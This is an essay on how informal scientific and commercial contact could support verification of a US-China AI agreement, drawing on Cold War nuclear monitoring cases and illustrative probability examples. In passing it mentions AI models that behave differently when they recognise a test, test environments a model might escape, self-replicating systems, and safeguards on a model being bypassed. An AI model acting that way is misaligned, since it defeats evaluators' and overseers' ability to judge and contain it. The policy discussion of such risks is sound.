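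On 12 June 2026, Anthropic said the US government had ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported that the order included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer and said it was working to restore access.

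National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the US order blocking foreign access to Anthropic's top models the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government was concerned that the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for cyber tasks might be bypassed. According to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026), Anthropic considered the order disproportionate. An order worded like this would shut out a British government tester as well as a Chinese customer, and a foreign engineer could lose access to a model she helped build.

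### The Nvidia case

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, after acknowledging in a memo to staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife. National Herald's *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang resigns, CFO Colette Kress named interim CEO* reports that American intelligence agencies suspect a Chinese businesswoman, with whom he allegedly had a relationship, of working for Beijing. The FBI is investigating concerns that she may have helped send Nvidia chips to China illegally.

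China rejects the allegation, and Trump said he believed Huang knew nothing of any link to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia gave no reason for the resignation. Its board, which opened an inquiry on 8 November, said it had no reason to believe the affair had compromised company secrets or national security, according to Beebom's *NVIDIA President Jensen Huang Resigns, Board Names Interim CEO* (2026).

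Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, wrote on X that the controversy had driven the remote-access rule. The controversy may have affected the timing, but the idea was older, since the House had passed its bill on remote access ten months earlier.

### Leaks against blindness

Supporters of restrictions can point out that some losses are irreversible. A government can't make a rival's engineers forget a training method or undo the copying of model weights. Intelligence services recruit through ordinary contact, as they did during the Soviet-American exchanges. Even if only one visitor in a thousand is a spy, that spy may take information worth more than everything the host country learns from the other 999, and has no reason to share anything useful in return.

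Opponents reply that a state which cuts a tie with a rival also loses the information that tie provided. If the new rule sends Chinese developers from data centres in Singapore to providers at home, American analysts will know less about how much compute the developers use. The rule may still achieve its purpose of leaving the developers with less compute, but it will be harder to tell whether it has worked.

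A licence requirement can avoid this drawback by producing information that a ban would destroy. The remote-access rule requires data centres to find out who owns their customers, and American officials learn from each licence application who wants computing power, how much and where. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The United States could have better records than before if companies apply for licences instead of leaving, but companies will stop applying, and stop providing this information, if officials refuse nearly every application.

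The case for restriction seems strongest for things that are valuable in themselves and reveal little about the other side, such as unreleased model weights. It is much weaker for broad limits on students, conferences and published research, because these stop many harmless conversations to prevent a few damaging ones, and a determined spy can get the information by other means.

Governments probably restrict contact more than this reasoning justifies, because leaks are easier to notice than the losses from restricting contact. If a visitor steals a design, there may be an investigation, a hearing and an official to blame, but nobody finds out when a visitor who would have noticed something important never comes. The agencies that decide on visas and export licences mostly have to answer for leaks.

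### Open and closed societies

Contact and closure also harm some countries more than others. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are less dangerous for a country with a free press and privately owned facilities, because outsiders already know much of what an inspector would see. In a closed country, the same visit could expose corruption, economic weakness or splits in the army. During the Cold War, the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it pushed for inspections to offset this, and the Soviet Union resisted them.

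Many Americans see a similar imbalance with China. Chinese analysts can read congressional reports, court records and a lively press without leaving Beijing, while American analysts have fewer such sources on China and depend more on people who have been inside Chinese companies. Exchanging equal numbers of visitors would therefore still leave one government knowing more than the other.

AI complicates this picture because a country and its companies can differ in how open they are. Leading Chinese developers publish weights that American testers can download, whereas the strongest American models run only on servers their developers control. The American government can probably learn more about China's released models than the Chinese government can about America's, but China is likely to learn more about the other side's military contracts and disputes between officials.

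Restricting contact doesn't remove the imbalance and may make it worse. If the United States and China stopped issuing visas to each other's researchers, Chinese analysts could still read the American press, but American analysts would lose sources they can't easily replace.

Suppose, using invented figures, that public records alone would reveal a secret project 40% of the time in the open country and 10% of the time in the closed one. Personal and commercial ties raise each figure by 20 percentage points. As in the earlier examples, each government starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the other has a secret project, and the chance of a false alarm is 10%.

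| Estimate of a secret project after a year without a sign | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| In the open country, as its rival sees it | 4.7% | 6.9% |
| In the closed country, as its rival sees it | 8.0% | 10.0% |

Although both governments lose the same number of visitors, the closed country's government can still draw some reassurance from a quiet year, while the open country's government learns nothing from one.

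## How informal contact can support a formal AI agreement

Informal contact between rival states can help a formal agreement at three stages. Before an agreement exists, scientists can work out what could be checked and show officials how to check it. While it is in force, people who trade with or visit the other state may notice things that contradict its declarations. If it collapses, people who still know each other can preserve some understanding of the other side until their governments start talking again.

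No AI agreement has got far enough to test the last two, so the best evidence comes from nuclear weapons. Much of the contact in the nuclear cases only loosely fits the definition of informal transparency, because its organisers set out to produce evidence. But no treaty required it, and participants also learned things nobody had planned to show them.

### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

In August 1985 Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. Its officials suggested that the Soviet Union might be cheating with small tests at its main site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, according to *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), an interview with the American physicist Frank von Hippel. The administration also accused Moscow of breaking a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about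 ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

That October Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, suggested to von Hippel that outsiders might monitor the Soviet pause in testing, but it was hard to find any who could. An international group of parliamentarians could not do it unless the United States also paused testing, and the administration would not let the US Geological Survey take part. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental group that did no seismology, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million.

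American seismologists set up the first station on 9 July, six weeks after the signing (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*). According to a story von Hippel heard from Velikhov, hardliners in the Politburo objected to letting foreigners monitor nuclear activities, and Gorbachev afterwards suggested dropping the project, but Velikhov told him the Americans were already there.

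The three stations formed a triangle around the test site, each 200–300 kilometres from it. The team began with portable instruments on the surface and later put better ones in boreholes up to 100 metres deep, where there was less noise. These instruments could record high frequencies, which help to tell an explosion from an earthquake. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) gives an example recorded in Norway in 1979. The recording shows only a distant earthquake at low frequencies, but at higher frequencies the earthquake fades and a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan stands out.

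The fullest account of the results is Amramina and Pilipenko's *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (2018). Three stations at that distance could reliably detect and locate explosions as small as 0.01 kilotons (10 tonnes of TNT). The teams checked this by setting off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes.

They also found that seismic waves lost less energy in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion could produce a signal more than twice as large as an American explosion of the same power. Anyone who used Nevada measurements to estimate the power of Soviet tests would therefore have overestimated it. Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that no test at Semipalatinsk had broken the 150-kiloton limit. Both worked at the institute that ran the Soviet side of the project, but some leading American seismologists had argued the same before the project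 began.

Amramina and Pilipenko concede that most of this did not surprise specialists. But the recordings were new. According to a US National Science Foundation grant summary published by Grantome, earlier regional data came from stations in Iran, Afghanistan and India, which the waves reached after crossing geologically active areas. The project gave non-seismologists something to look at instead of a dispute between experts.

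### Where each government drew the line

The Soviet authorities let the Americans choose where to put their stations and gave them geological data, but kept them out of the test site. In February 1987, after an American test, Gorbachev said he no longer felt bound by the pause in testing. The Soviets then told the Americans to switch off their instruments for at least three days. Thomas Cochran, who led the project for the NRDC, had asked Gorbachev for permission to keep them running, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. The team had known from early on that it would have to shut down for a test.

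The stations could therefore show that the Soviet Union was not testing, but they could not measure a test. Moscow probably wanted to avoid giving American analysts good recordings that would help them work out the power of its warheads. This limit hardly affected checks on the pause, because the Americans knew from the order to switch off that a test was coming. Shutdowns every few weeks for "maintenance" would have mattered a great deal, since the quiet periods in between would then have been very weak evidence that the Soviet Union had stopped testing.

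Washington was stricter than Moscow about access. When Soviet seismologists came to choose their station sites in November 1986, the State Department would not let them into Nevada, so they chose the sites from documents. The NRDC reported that the administration would grant access only if the visitors also watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a measuring device that has to sit close to the blast. The administration wanted Moscow to accept CORRTEX for checking compliance with the 1974 treaty. The Soviet side replied that the seismologists were the wrong people to send to such a demonstration. The Nevada-area stations started work in early 1988.

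Some of what the two sides learned counts as informal transparency in the strict sense. Soviet engineers who inspected the American instruments in Dallas reported that they performed about as well as the best Soviet ones but were well ahead in technology and readiness for use. Visiting Americans could also have learned how little Soviet scientists were allowed to read. Soviet censors had been cutting articles about the alleged treaty violations out of Western journals, including articles that argued the Soviet Union was innocent.

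### How far the project influenced official talks

The project's clearest effect in the United States was in Congress. Representative Edward Markey displayed the first recording in the House chamber. On 8 August 1986 the House voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests for a year. The NRDC wrote that several moderates had seen the project as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. Christopher Paine, who worked on the measure for Markey, recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that the vote surprised even supporters of a test ban.

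Negotiators from the House and Senate dropped the measure that autumn, days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. Congress did not pass a law to stop American testing until 1992. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, so the 1986 project was at most one of several causes of the law.

By von Hippel's own account, the Reagan and Bush administrations did not respond to the pressure for a ban. Amramina and Pilipenko credit the project with helping to bring about the 1974 treaty's 1990 protocol, which allowed inspections and seismic monitoring in the country doing the testing. The protocol did come after the project, but the NRDC's report shows that better checks on the 1974 treaty were already a top priority for the administration in 1986, so Washington had wanted something like the protocol all along.

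The effect in Moscow is easier to see, because the government allowed something it had refused for decades. *The paradox of state strength*, a study of Soviet and Russian security policy, concludes that foreign and Soviet disarmament advocates had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing in the 1980s, but became less effective after 1989, as the political system opened up. Velikhov's access to Gorbachev may explain much of this, since in a centralised state one adviser who convinces the leader can achieve more than many advocates who convince the public.

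Participants wrote most of these accounts, and they naturally remember the project as important. The project seems to have badly weakened one argument against a test ban, that Moscow would never allow monitoring on its soil, but it didn't supply the political will for a ban.

### A visit to a treaty violation

An episode from 1987 shows how contact can help while an agreement is in force. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required each side to put its early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards. American officials said that a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, broke this rule. Some of them feared a worse violation, that the radar was meant to direct a missile-defence system.

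Velikhov took an American group to see the radar, including three members of the House and two journalists. Von Hippel and colleagues report that the building had no protection against nearby nuclear explosions, and that the spacing of the receivers implied a wavelength too long for directing a battle. The visitors concluded that it was an early-warning radar, though its location still violated the treaty. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and workers began to take the radar down.

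The United States already knew where the radar was, but the visitors contributed evidence of what it was for, from features that the Soviet Union could not easily have faked in a building of that size. Informal visits could help in a similar way if satellites found a large undeclared data centre. Engineers who had been inside might be able to say whether its network suited training AI models or serving customers. Such features are harder to change than software, though the owner could still decide which halls the engineers saw.

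### Twenty years of practice in Geneva

The official route to a test ban was much slower. From 1976, seismologists appointed by their governments met at the disarmament conference in Geneva as the Group of Scientific Experts. They worked out how stations in many countries could pool their data, but did not negotiate a ban. They ran large trials that began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. The first relied mainly on summary figures, such as wave arrival times, while in the later ones participants also exchanged full recordings. The monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty drew on this work.

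Daley sees the group as evidence that shared technical testing can come before political agreement. He also calls it an imperfect model, because it needed two decades and an existing arms-control system. For AI, he suggests short, repeated rounds of testing, which could start as unofficial exercises or as separate national ones. These should measure what a monitoring system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

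In one possible exercise, an American team would train models on a small cluster of older chips, sometimes exceeding an agreed limit and sometimes staying below it. A Chinese team would try to tell which from the records that a treaty might provide, and then the teams would swap roles. After fifty rounds, they would know how often the records lead to the wrong conclusion, and neither side would have shown the other a modern laboratory.

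Joint tests also carry risks. In July 1989 Soviet and American physicists tried out radiation detectors on a Soviet cruiser carrying a nuclear-armed missile. A Soviet detector on a helicopter picked up the warhead from up to 70 metres away, although American negotiators had said that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles from ordinary ones without intrusive checks. Von Hippel and colleagues add that Soviet physicists later disclosed having flown the same system over American ships.

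### The nuclear laboratory exchanges

From 1994, the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with Chinese counterparts, including the academy that designs China's warheads. They discussed how to store and track nuclear material and how to verify arms-control agreements. In July 1998, they demonstrated equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material at an institute in Beijing. Both sides had agreed on security rules in advance, and they shared general techniques and procedures rather than designs.

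In May 1999 a US House committee led by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing American warhead designs. It described scientific exchanges as one of the ways China could spy. Stanford scholars criticised the report later that year for errors and weak evidence, but by then the exchanges had ended. The Cox Report may not have been the only reason they ended. Also in May, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and China suspended arms-control talks with the United States.

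Cooperation on nuclear security resumed in the 2000s, mostly through civilian bodies. Scientists who had met in the 1990s still knew each other, but their knowledge of each other's laboratories was becoming outdated. The precautions could reduce leaks, but they could not defend participants against a political accusation, because nobody can prove that five years of conversations revealed nothing.

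The quarrel that destroys an agreement is likely to damage informal contact too, which is discouraging for anyone who wants contact to preserve knowledge when an agreement fails. The seismologists did better than the laboratory exchanges. Their stations stayed in place after the Soviet pause in testing ended, and seven months after Moscow made the Americans switch them off, the American and Soviet teams were setting off chemical explosions together in Kazakhstan. The seismologists still had the support of Gorbachev and Velikhov, while the laboratory exchanges no longer had similar support in Washington in 1999.

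### Unofficial talks on AI

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, among the best known, have brought together senior scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for funding for research on verification.

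These public statements show foreign governments what leading Chinese scientists were willing to sign, which is especially useful when those scientists advise Chinese officials. But the statements don't show that any official acted on them, and a later policy that resembles one may have come from somewhere else.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference, the former White House official David Edelman says that the dialogue explores policy ideas and that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Ryan Hass, who also takes part, says that sudden progress sometimes follows meetings that seem to achieve nothing.

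Neither man names a policy that came out of the dialogue. The 2024 commitment on human control of nuclear weapons falls within the dialogue's subject, so the dialogue may well have contributed to it. But the deniability that lets participants speak freely also leaves outsiders with no record for judging the dialogue's influence.

The first official talks suggest that any influence had limits. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for about five years when the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. DefenseScoop (2024) describes that meeting as the first product of an agreement between Biden and Xi the year before. Yet Hass calls it "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and what they would achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that it stalled because political and technical counterparts didn't match up. An experienced go-between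 could have warned both governments about this mismatch, but either no one did or the warning was ignored.

Ideas for the next stage are modest. At a Brookings event on 6 October 2026, Kyle Chan suggested that the governments start with "selective sharing" about incidents, some of it based on public information. Matt Sheehan proposed technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and on how to build a test environment that a model can't escape. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was not a suitable approach at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the data for it. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports all three views. If Lewis is right about the data, an obvious first task for unofficial technical work is to help supply it.

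### Three inspections and a hundred sites

Daley's model agreement would require two states to declare any training run above a certain size in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state has 100 large data centres and is hiding such a run in one of them. The agreement allows three inspections a year, and inspectors who reach the right site always recognise the run. If they choose three sites at random, they have a 3% chance of finding it in a year.

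Now suppose that suppliers, former staff and published papers let the other state narrow the search to 10 sites, and that the list includes the right one 60% of the time. The chance becomes

$$0.6 \times \frac{3}{10} = 0.18,$$

or 18%. The same three inspections are six times as likely to succeed. The result depends heavily on how good the leads are and how inspectors use them.

| How inspectors choose the three sites | Chance of finding the run |
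|---|---|
| At random from all 100 | 3% |
| From a list of 10 that includes the right site 60% of the time | 18% |
| From the same list, but half the correct leads arrive after the run has ended | 9% |
| Two from that list and one from the other 90 | 12% |
| From a list of 10 that includes the right site only 2% of the time | 0.6% |

Leads that arrive late are a serious problem when monitoring AI. Daley points out that if monitors discover a training run only after someone has finished the model and copied it, the other state learns about the run but gets no warning.

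The last row shows what happens if the cheating state plants false leads. A list of 10 sites chosen at random would include the right one 10% of the time, so a list that includes it less often is worse than no list. Inspectors can protect themselves by using one of the three inspections on a site that nobody has mentioned. This lowers the chance of success from 18% to 12% when the leads are good, but a cheating state can no longer assume its hidden site is safe because it is off the list.

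### When one disguise defeats both

Informal evidence can also raise an alarm by itself. Suppose formal monitoring would detect a hidden run 50% of the time and informal contact 30% of the time. If the two fail independently, the chance that at least one detects the run is

$$1 - (0.5 \times 0.7) = 0.65.$$

But inspectors and foreign suppliers may both miss a training run for the same reason. If a state hides the run inside an army base, uses only chips made at home and employs only trusted staff, the run is harder for both to detect. The next example assumes that the state's concealment is equally likely to be poor or good.

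| | Poor concealment | Good concealment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal monitoring detects the run | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Informal contact detects it | 59% | 1% | 30% |
| At least one detects it | 98% | 6% | 52% |

Each method detects as much on average as before, but together they detect only 52%, because nearly everything that informal contact catches here would have been caught anyway. An analyst who assumed the two methods were independent would report 65%, and that estimate would be furthest off for the most careful cheaters.

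At the other extreme, every step that hid a run from inspectors would expose it to outsiders. The two methods would then never catch the same run, and the combined chance of catching a run would be 80%. Real cases probably fall between these extremes. The most useful informal sources are therefore people the formal system does not cover, such as builders and purchasing staff. A foreign chip maker's sales records add less if the agreement already counts chips.

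### Complement or excuse

Critics can fairly object that informal contact gives governments an excuse for weak verification. Inspections are expensive and intrusive, and a minister who wants to avoid them can say that the country would hear about any large secret project anyway. In the example with independent detection, giving up formal monitoring would cut the chance of detection from 65% to 30%. If relations then worsened and most visitors went home, that chance might fall to 5%.

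The Semipalatinsk project shows why informal contact cannot replace a formal agreement. When Moscow told the Americans to switch off their stations, they had to obey, and the order broke no treaty. If a treaty had required the stations, the order would have been a violation that the United States could protest. Voluntary measures between governments have the same weakness. War on the Rocks (2026) gives the example of Russia, which announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its forces under a European confidence-building agreement. The article also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

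Informal evidence partly replaces inspections when it is used as a separate alarm, and makes them more valuable when it is used to decide where inspectors go. As an alarm, it raises the chance of catching a hidden run by 30 percentage points where there is no formal monitoring, but by only 15 where formal monitoring already catches half of all hidden runs. In the earlier example, each random inspection raises that chance by one percentage point, while each inspection guided by good leads raises it by six. A government with good informal sources therefore has more reason to demand inspections.

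The objection is weaker today than it would be during treaty negotiations. The United States and China have no AI inspections to give up, and their official incident channel has no verification. But once negotiators start trading inspections for other concessions, they should work out what the formal measures would catch on their own, because an agreement that is acceptable only while foreign engineers keep visiting will stop being acceptable when the visits end.

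### Evidence that nobody can cite

Suppose a foreign engineer tells her government about a suspicious data centre. If the government reveals what she saw, the owner can check the visitor log and work out who reported it. She may lose her job, and any local colleague who let her in may go to prison. If the government keeps her account secret, it has no evidence to show for its accusation, and the accused state will call the accusation a lie.

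Treaty rules can make it easier or harder to act on informal information. The INF Treaty gave each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections at listed sites, which it could use without having to give reasons, so an American official could act on a rumour without mentioning it. If the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty entered into force, a state would have to base an inspection request on the treaty's own monitoring data or on its own technical information, not on an engineer's story, and 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve the request.

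An AI agreement that is meant to use informal leads would need at least a few inspections that require no explanation, since an explanation could reveal the source. The choice of site can still give a source away, particularly if inspectors go straight to the one building that a foreigner visited the month before. Inspecting some other sites as well helps hide the source. Delaying the inspection also helps, but a training run may be over in weeks.

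A government can also use the lead to look for evidence it can show. The engineer's remark might prompt analysts to buy satellite pictures of the cooling towers or compare the site's power supply with its declared use. They could then present the pictures without mentioning her.

States might adapt Daley's proposal for testing monitoring systems to handle evidence that they can't make public at all. He wants a panel, trusted by both sides, to examine sensitive assessments, keep the methods secret, and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. A similar panel could hear a state's evidence of cheating. However, the accused state would want its own members on the panel, and few intelligence agencies would describe a source to those members.

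### Room for experts to talk

Most proposals for protecting expert contact start by listing topics to exclude. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the official US-China talks to exchanges of technical practice on shared risks, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. They want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts. A short agenda also lets participants show later what they were supposed to discuss, which would have helped the nuclear laboratories in 1999.

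Confidential talks can still produce a public record. The eighth round of a track II dialogue on the digital economy, held in Beijing in October 2025, was off the record but produced a joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Officials and journalists can quote the text without knowing who argued for what. Having a regular way to pass advice to government also matters. According to Physics Today, the US National Academy of Sciences began its own talks with Soviet scientists in 1981 so it could advise the American government on opportunities for arms control.

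Governments could do more to support informal contact by promising visas for named meetings, telling researchers in writing which subjects they may discuss, and promising to keep intelligence officers from giving participants lists of questions. The last promise would be the most valuable and the hardest to check. If one scientist were caught collecting information for an intelligence agency, opponents of the exchange could use the case to argue for ending it.

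Chan argues that Chinese participants need a "green light from the top" before real discussion can start, and the travel warnings given to Chinese AI researchers suggest he is right. But the authorities that approve a meeting can also choose who attends and give every participant the same briefing. The organisers could ask to fill some places themselves with younger researchers, chosen on the basis of their published papers. Beijing might refuse, and so might Washington if the Chinese side asked for the same.
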